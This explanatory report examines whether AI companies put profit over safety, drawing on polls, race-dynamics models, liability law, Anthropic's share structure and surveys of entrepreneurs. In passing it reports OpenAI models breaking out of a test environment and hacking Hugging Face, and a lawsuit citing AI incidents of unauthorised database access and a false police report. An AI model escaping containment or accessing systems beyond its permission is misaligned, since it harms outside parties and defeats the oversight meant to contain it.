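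It is less clear that the bias misleads people about AI safety. Competition rewards good behaviour when customers can see it and care about it. Customers soon notice that a chatbot is slow, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and the weapon's victims might never have been customers. Profitable companies also have more money to spend on philanthropy and environmental projects, which could explain the expert ratings even if profit doesn't cause good conduct.

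Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied what people expect profit-seeking to do to society, but people can also misjudge how strongly money motivates others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in 1998 that people expected a payment to raise others' willingness to give blood by more than it did. Chip Heath found in 1999 that people thought others cared more than they themselves did about pay, and less about rewards such as learning new things. If the same is true in the AI industry, someone could know exactly what an AI researcher earns and still overestimate how much the money affects her decisions. But these studies involved ordinary sums, so they may not tell us much about a founder with a stake worth billions.

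Corporate cynicism is the expectation that companies and their leaders act from self-interest without regard for ethics or law. In *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, Barcellos and Emett (2025) asked 1,225 American adults how common different kinds of misconduct were among public companies. On average, people thought that 47% of companies had published unreliable accounts in the previous year, while about 6% of companies correct their accounts in a typical year. They also thought that more than half of companies underpaid their taxes or committed tax fraud. Younger and poorer people were more cynical, but education made no detectable difference.

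Barcellos and Emett then tested whether beliefs about profit caused the cynicism. They asked 300 people to think about either large companies, with thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, or small ones, with no more than 50 employees. People were much more cynical about the large companies. About three-quarters of the difference was statistically linked to a belief that large companies were keener on profit. Barcellos and Emett accept that cynicism might instead lead people to see a profit motive. Anthropic counts as large by this definition, so the experiment suggests that people would be cynical about it whatever it did.

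Personal interest can make people less cynical about companies. In a later experiment, people who imagined themselves as investors were less cynical about profit-first companies than those who imagined themselves as observers. AI company staff often own shares, so their more favourable view of their employers may be biased too. Even if the public is prejudiced, staff opinion can't be assumed to be neutral.

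### How wrong the public is

The 47% and 6% figures measure different things. Barcellos and Emett asked people to include companies that should have corrected their accounts and didn't, while the 6% covers only companies that did. If only a third of unreliable accounts came to light, which is roughly what Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud, the true figure would be about 18%. For it to reach 47%, about seven out of eight companies with unreliable accounts would have to escape correction. That is possible, but nothing in the study suggests it, so the public probably overestimates the share of companies with unreliable accounts.

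Part of the overestimate may come from ignorance rather than cynicism. People with no idea what share of companies publish bad accounts may choose a number near the middle of the scale, and 47% is close to half even though the slider started at zero, which should have pulled guesses down. People's estimates of misconduct also correlated only weakly (0.17) with their scores on a separate cynicism questionnaire, so differences in cynicism account for about 3% of the differences in the estimates.

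Verasight asked the same people whether eight types of company do more good or more harm, and the answers varied a lot by type. This suggests the public is not equally cynical about every industry, so its opinion of AI companies may contain some information about them.

| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% |
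| Prediction markets | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 42% | 20% |

Tobacco companies and banks both pursue profit, but 75% of people think tobacco companies do more harm than good and only 20% think so of banks. An anti-profit bias alone can't explain that gap, and people clearly take account of what an industry sells. They place AI companies between oil and pharmaceuticals, so they are far from thinking them uniquely bad. But the question was about harm, and an industry could do harm with good motives or do good purely for money.

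Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a Pew report from April 2025 in which 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Since the experts know more about AI, the public's distrust doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance of the technology. But the experts could still share the public's general bias against profit, which knowing about AI wouldn't necessarily remove.

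A biased belief can still be right about a particular industry. Barcellos and Emett note that cynicism can be accurate when a company really is involved in misconduct. But the bias makes the belief weaker evidence. Suppose the public would call 80% of profit-first companies profit-first, and also 70% of companies that aren't. Someone who starts out thinking a company has a 50% chance of being profit-first, and then learns that the public thinks it is, should raise that estimate to only 53% (0.8 ÷ 1.5). If the public made the same mistake about only 30% of the other companies, the estimate should rise to 73% (0.8 ÷ 1.1). Nobody knows the real error rates for AI companies, because measuring them would require an independent record of which companies are profit-first.

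The polls are even weaker evidence on whether profit-first people are a minority. Their questions were about companies and their leaders, not the share of engineers who would accept an unsafe release for money or the share of decisions in which profit took priority. The respondents were also all American. Pollsters would learn more by describing a case in which profit conflicts with another goal and asking people what they think an AI company would do.

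Changes in public opinion are also hard to interpret, because both easy statements and acts that require sacrifice can improve people's opinion of a company. In another of Barcellos and Emett's experiments, people became less cynical about companies after reading quotations in which the companies said they had responsibilities beyond profit. When Slingshot Strategies told people about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, people in both parties praised the company's refusal, and some saw the blacklisting as a point in its favour. They may have been judging Anthropic's motives, or simply agreeing with it about surveillance and weapons.

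## How claims about motive are used in the public debate over AI

People who think AI companies care only about profit often cite that belief in other debates, such as whether AI is dangerous or whether governments should regulate it. Critics were making such arguments years earlier, but warnings from inside the industry set off a new round in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic, describing the pursuit of superintelligence as "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Critics replied that such warnings were advertising, or a way to get laws that would hurt competitors.

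### Warnings as marketing

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about extinction also advertises AI. The reasoning is that AI companies have spent so much that they can earn it back only if people use AI in nearly every part of their lives. People will do that only if they think the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation.

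Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the risks may be real. Richard Seymour makes a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

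The best evidence for the argument is that the warnings haven't deterred investors. Anthropic's listing raised a record sum just over two months after Amodei's essay. But investors also knew that the company's sales were growing extremely fast, so the listing's success doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

Some people in the business think the warnings do harm. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, which has fuelled opposition to new data centres. Jensen Huang mocks apocalyptic warnings, although Nvidia would sell more chips if the warnings increased demand for AI. The companies' own advertisements avoid such warnings. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies could still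 be using frightening claims to impress investors while showing consumers a more cheerful message.

The warnings are also older than the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, talked about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

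Many people with no AI product to sell also warn about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, began campaigning about the dangers in 2023. Since leaving Google, Hinton has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

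Alexander concludes that the marketing story is "clearly false". He has good evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to sell products, but Serazio's claim is about the warnings' effect on sales, and a sincere warning can still impress a customer. A researcher could test this effect by showing business customers the same product with and without a warning from its maker and asking how much they would pay.

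### Rules that would shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain influence over the rules for their own industry and use it to protect themselves. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He argues that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only it can easily comply with, which drives out startups and developers of free, open models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown, Sacks told AI companies to slow down if they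 wanted to, but not to ask for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The argument has supporters across the political spectrum. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao, who want tougher action against monopolies, dismiss the request for an exemption as "a ruse". In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026), Doescher argues that Anthropic can't afford serious new competition unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

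The best evidence for the argument is that rules often cost a large company little and a small one a lot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about 0.1% of its revenue from July to September 2026, but a startup with $30 million in the bank would struggle to survive.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Such an exemption would save the startup the $20 million.

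An exemption for small companies wouldn't necessarily help one that had grown just large enough to challenge the leaders. It also wouldn't address Sacks's complaint about open models. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objects to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by theft, because American startups build their products on them. Such a startup could be exempt from every safety rule and still lose the model it depends on. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models.

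Kahn also argues that a rule can favour big companies and still be worth having. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

Some critics see a profit motive when AI companies ask for regulation, and others see one when companies resist it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says AI companies fought regulation for years and only then warned about the dangers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Both groups of critics can be right about different companies or different bills, so lobbying records are more useful than general statements about regulation.

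### When a speaker's motive matters

A motive can explain why somebody makes a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Listeners have more reason to consider the motive when they can't check the claim themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI might benefit from appearing to have powerful models, but Hugging Face could examine its own computers for evidence of the break-in. If OpenAI had instead announced that an unreleased model could break into any bank, and had refused to let anyone test it, outsiders would have had only its word, and its motives would have mattered a great deal.

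Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a publicity motive should weaken a company's warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and then hears the company warn that it is. They think the company would issue the warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because of the publicity. Their estimate should rise to 27%. If the warning came from a tester with nothing to gain, who would also warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous but only 15% of the time if it weren't, their estimate should rise to 60%.

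Even if the company would have issued the warning just as often for a harmless model, the estimate should stay at 20%. A suspicious motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely, so people are wrong to go from "they would say that" to "so it isn't true."

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount reassurance from people with financial interests of their own. Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is a venture capitalist and LeCun runs an AI company, so both have financial reasons to prefer light regulation. Reid Hoffman, who says his firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" in Fortune (2025).

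Forecasts of extinction are harder to judge because nobody can test them in advance. Listeners can still examine the reasoning and check whether people with different interests reach the same conclusion. But if academics and campaigners all base their views on the same company's reports, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those reports.

### The "doomer" label

People who worry about AI face stereotypes too. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews AI researchers off the record and attends their parties and conferences. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The label suggests a pessimist with little drive who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. People instead gain status by sounding reckless. The startup Mechanize promises to automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, has used the slogan "Cheat on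 everything".

Sun thinks the label "doomer" matters most for career choices. Few people have the skills to build advanced AI, so it makes a difference whether they choose to make models safer or more capable. If caution looks timid, impressionable young people may avoid safety work. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because Hinton and other famous scientists have warned about the risks. In Washington, Sun says, "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult in policy arguments.

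She knows the researchers well, but she doesn't have figures for how many people the label has put off. If she is right, the label also gives engineers a reason to hide safety concerns in surveys.

Critics also describe safety advocates as a cult. Seymour nearly does so when he writes that their online forums "have long pustulated with excitable discussions" of the probability of doom. Other critics see them as tools of the industry. Sacks, for instance, has questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

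These two stereotypes don't fit together well, since cult members believe what they say and hired advocates may not. Both give people a reason to ignore an argument without answering it. But it is fair to ask whether an evaluator is independent when it has seen evidence that the public can't. METR's critics could look at who pays for and chooses its tests, and who can stop it from publishing the results.

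### Newsrooms and courts

When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks many journalists became wary after the cryptocurrency boom, when grand promises came to little and fraud was common. She now sees this suspicion as a bias. To check a claim, she asks companies, academics, independent experts and people in both political parties. If many of them agree, as they do about the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, she concludes the claim probably isn't hype.

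In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that journalists repeat alarming percentages and seldom ask for evidence. Both could be right, because Sun was talking about claims about what AI can do, and Jones mainly about forecasts of extinction. But three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Jones also listed loss of control among the fears that hadn't come true, a claim he could have checked without knowing anyone's motives.

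The companies' warnings have also ended up in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

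Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and add that independent experts agree.

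Public Citizen had called the industry's warnings hypocritical three months earlier. It can still use them in court without contradicting itself, because a warning can be both hypocritical and true. In addition to the quotations, the plaintiffs list incidents that a court can investigate, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

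The lawsuit counts against the marketing argument, since a company that made up a danger to attract customers would have given its opponents evidence for shutting it down. But companies may not have expected this.

Calling for a slowdown also carries legal risks. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down. The four say such a deal would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

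### Planning for the worst company

It can be sensible for a regulator to assume that companies care only about profit, even if some don't. A law has to work on the least careful company and keep working after a careful company changes its leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is leading the race, and it doesn't follow that the industry should regulate itself.

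Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of releasing a disastrous model in a given year, and a fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 23%. Eliminating the risk at the four careful companies would reduce it only to 20%, while making the fifth as careful as the others would reduce it to about 5%.

In the same example, a regulator that believed the stereotype and thought all five companies were equally bad might divide its inspectors equally among them, putting four-fifths of its effort where it could do the least good. To do better, it would have to find out which company was dangerous by using inspections and incident records rather than what the companies say about themselves.

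Treating all the companies as the same also gives them less reason to behave well. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and its rivals accepted them, but customers who think every company is equally greedy have no reason to reward the refusal. Even a company interested only in profit would be more careful if customers, recruits and regulators could tell it apart from its competitors.

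## How a company can put profit first even if its staff do not

A company can release a risky model even if most of its engineers would rather have delayed it and nobody at the company puts profit first. Its managers may fear a rival, its investors may threaten to withhold money, and the engineers who objected may already have left.

### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two AI companies each have to choose between being careful and racing. The table shows what each gets, with company A's payoff first.

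| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

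The companies would make the same choices if the payoffs measured safety instead of profit. Suppose each point stands for a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, by the company's own estimate. Company A trusts its own engineers more than B's. It puts the chance at 80% if it races alone, 60% if both are careful and either might finish first, 20% if both race, and zero if B races alone. A's managers would then race even if they cared only about safety. B's managers, who trust their own engineers more, would do the same.

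Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition think no company can risk slowing down alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes these payoffs. It argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, because it makes disaster more likely, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and encourages opponents to race too. Suppose being careful together is worth 4 to each company and racing alone is worth only 3. Each company should then be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. The companies could avoid a race without better motives, as long as they trusted each other to be careful.

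The companies could try to build that trust with an agreement. But in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of competition law may discourage even useful cooperation, such as telling each other about accidents or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

Experiments suggest that competition changes how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Their taste for risk therefore didn't fully explain their choices. The players weren't running companies, but a manager whose company is losing customers may be similarly tempted.

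### How distrust makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

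A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

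With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The model doesn't include the teams' reasons for wanting to win. A team could have high enmity because it wants the whole market, or because it believes its rivals would misuse AI. Either way, it would cut the same corners. In the model, two teams that trusted each other a little more would take no risk.

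More competitors also make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that has a similar result. When more companies share the resources, a larger part of those resources goes towards speed.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that teams choose their safety level only once and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. Real companies release new models every few months and can respond to their rivals.

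### The most a company can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. The owners of a company worth $50 billion therefore can't lose more than $50 billion, however much harm the company does.

Suppose this company can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the profit. But the company's own expected loss is only 1% of its $50 billion value, or $0.5 billion, so a profit-first board would release the model. The expected loss would still be $0.5 billion if the damage were $100 trillion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth, even if the world ends. The directors might refuse because the damage would hurt them too, but then they wouldn't be acting only for profit.

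Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they couldn't fully compensate the people they might harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental accidents. Trout asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet and Meta easily could, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt in 2025 unless investors had given them more money.

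Anthropic has grown much richer since then. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026. It could pay $20 billion, but not $1 trillion. Anthropic has warned investors that insurance might not cover the rest.

Trout nevertheless thinks the race for customers matters more than limited liability. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, or even $80 billion. Competition gives companies much more reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts, than to prevent a rare disaster, because doing so wouldn't reliably attract customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in this debate too.

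### How a company loses its objectors

A company can end up with few cautious people without a policy against them. Suppose half of all qualified researchers think frontier AI is too dangerous to build, and 80% of that half refuse to apply for jobs at the company. If everyone else applies and the company hires at random from the applicants, worried people will make up 17% of its staff. If 20% of them leave each year, compared with 5% of their colleagues, they will make up 11% of the original staff who remain after three years.

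The other 89% don't have to put profit first. Some may think the risk is small. Others may have no strong opinion because AI is just a job to them, and they think more about their families and whether they enjoy the work. But the company now meets less resistance when it takes a risk. Hiring can also favor people who don't put profit first, as when Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates whether they would put the mission ahead of the share price.

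Workers who stay and object have trouble coordinating. If 200 engineers refused to work on a release, the managers would probably have to delay it, but an engineer who refuses alone risks her career for a delay of a few days, because her manager can give the task to someone else. All 200 might be willing to refuse together and still work on the release, because none of them knows how many others would join.

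Staff may also not know there is anything to object to. A tester may know that a model failed a safety test, a product manager the launch date, and a lawyer that the company promised not to release models that fail. Unless they talk to each other, none of them will realise that the launch would break the promise. Companies often restrict information for ordinary reasons, such as preventing leaks, so this can happen without anyone planning it.

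### "Better us than them"

Employees who know about a risk may still support taking it, because if their company goes bankrupt, its customers and researchers may move to a less careful one. A company that prospers can also argue for better laws and pay for safety research.

They may be right. But only one of the five leading companies can be the safest, so if the staff of all five believe theirs is, at least four groups are wrong. The staff only need to believe that their company is better than whichever one would replace it. This weaker belief is easier to defend because it could be true at every company except the worst.

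Someone who believes this may support the same releases as a colleague who puts profit first. One safeguard would be to decide in advance which risks she would oppose even if that meant the company fell behind its rivals.

### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

Some critics think the motives of staff and founders hardly matter, because leading models cost billions of dollars and investors will fund the companies that promise the highest returns. On this view, a company that gives up profit for safety must change its behaviour or run out of money.

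OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes how nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff, so it took him back, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

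Investors fund companies whose founders keep most of the votes, even though they cannot force those companies to maximise profit. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, an arrangement that usually lets founders keep control. Anthropic raised a record sum while giving public shareholders almost no say.

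Investors' willingness to give up votes does not show that they will give up profit. They may trust founders who own a lot of shares to make everyone rich. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

Founders with voting control still need investors' money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, far more than it has in the bank, even after the listing. If investors lost faith, the founders could keep their votes but be unable to pay for that capacity.

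The critics' claim is therefore too strong. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders couldn't vote him out if he delayed a model for a year. But he probably couldn't give up most of Meta's profits for a decade and still afford to compete.

### What directors owe shareholders

Directors of a conventional American company have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. But courts rarely overrule ordinary business decisions, so directors can delay a product if they have a plausible business reason.

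Directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis says the directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run Twitter.

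Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse. They must consider shareholders' interests, the public purpose and the people the company affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the law doesn't say how much weight to give each, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. It allows directors to put safety first when safety and profit conflict, but rarely forces them to.

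There is little precedent for how directors of a huge public benefit corporation will use this freedom. The publicly traded examples ABC News gives, such as the glasses company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both AI companies are public benefit corporations, so the more important difference between them is who chooses the directors.

### Who chooses the directors

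The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and has a committee that can veto decisions about safety. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would usually have to overrule themselves.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries about what more independent directors might do. According to Gioino, he and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them and gave that company permanent rights to sell it there. Fried thinks that in 2023 OpenAI's board also achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

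Anthropic divides power differently. Anthropic's filing describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
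| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which means that trustees must manage it for a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve and one teaches physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governing a company, but not specifically to judging AI safety.

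The founders can elect the other directors and, according to Mowshowitz, can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes of their single Class F share are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

These rules make it difficult for outside shareholders to force Anthropic to put profit first, but they don't stop the founders from doing so. The founders have the power to give up profit for safety, but they also have a large financial reason not to. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. If the company is worth $1 trillion, each will still own shares worth about $2.8 billion after keeping their promise to give away 80%.

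### When a company is more careful than its staff

A company can also behave more carefully than its people's motives suggest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and each company chooses how fast to develop its AI. If the leading company gets too far ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

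Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they advanced only as fast as safety research. If racing also brought a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, the risk would outweigh the extra growth, and both would do better by slowing down together. They might still race if each expected the other to. But when the risk is high enough, racing stops being stable in the model, and even a company that cares about disaster only because it would put the company out of business slows down.

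Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect in their model, where the chance of disaster with two teams and an enmity of 1 rose from 50% to 67% when the teams knew how skilled they were. Their teams choose only once, so they may cut corners because of what they know, but they can't use that knowledge to punish a rival for racing. The newer model is probably closer to the AI industry in this respect, since companies keep watching and reacting to each other.

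Directors can also be more cautious than employees. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, and the staff helped to bring him back by threatening to leave. They may have acted out of loyalty, fear for their jobs or a belief that the board was wrong, so the threat doesn't prove that they put profit first. But Anthropic's trustees could face a similar conflict with staff, since the trustees have no financial stake in a release that might make many employees richer.

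A company can therefore be either less careful or more careful than its staff.

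## Surveys and interviews of founders, tech workers and AI researchers

Researchers have surveyed or interviewed founders, tech workers, AI researchers and the staff of AI companies, but they have mostly asked about politics, risk and the economy rather than motives. The answers don't show whether people put profit first. An engineer could believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, vote for strict regulation and still take a job at OpenAI for the shares.

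### What technology entrepreneurs want from government

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs about politics in February 2017. They approached 4,245 people listed as founders or chief executives in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16%) answered, and the researchers dropped 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left 603. A typical respondent was a millionaire running a company with about 100 employees. People whose companies had closed were less likely to answer, probably because their email addresses no longer worked.

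Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election, and 9% Donald Trump. Large majorities wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But 82% also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence. The researchers asked several groups which combination of policies came closest to their views:

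| Preferred policy | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't regulate business tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Do both | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Regulate business tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The last column comes from only about 70 people, but the entrepreneurs clearly differ from both sets of donors.

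Many of the entrepreneurs would have had to pay the taxes they supported, which suggests they don't simply want whatever makes them richer. But answering a survey doesn't raise anyone's taxes. Broockman and colleagues point out that even someone with a strong financial interest may favour what seems right when their own choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. An entrepreneur could sincerely support a higher tax rate and still put profit first at work, where her decision does affect the outcome.

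### Whether self-interest explains the dislike of regulation

Entrepreneurs may oppose regulation because it often costs them money. Broockman and colleagues tested this by asking entrepreneurs about regulating industries in which most of them had no stake.

In one experiment, half the respondents, chosen at random, said whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half said whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most of the public thought the florists' pricing was unfair, including 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The entrepreneurs were therefore defending a general principle about prices, not just a technology company.

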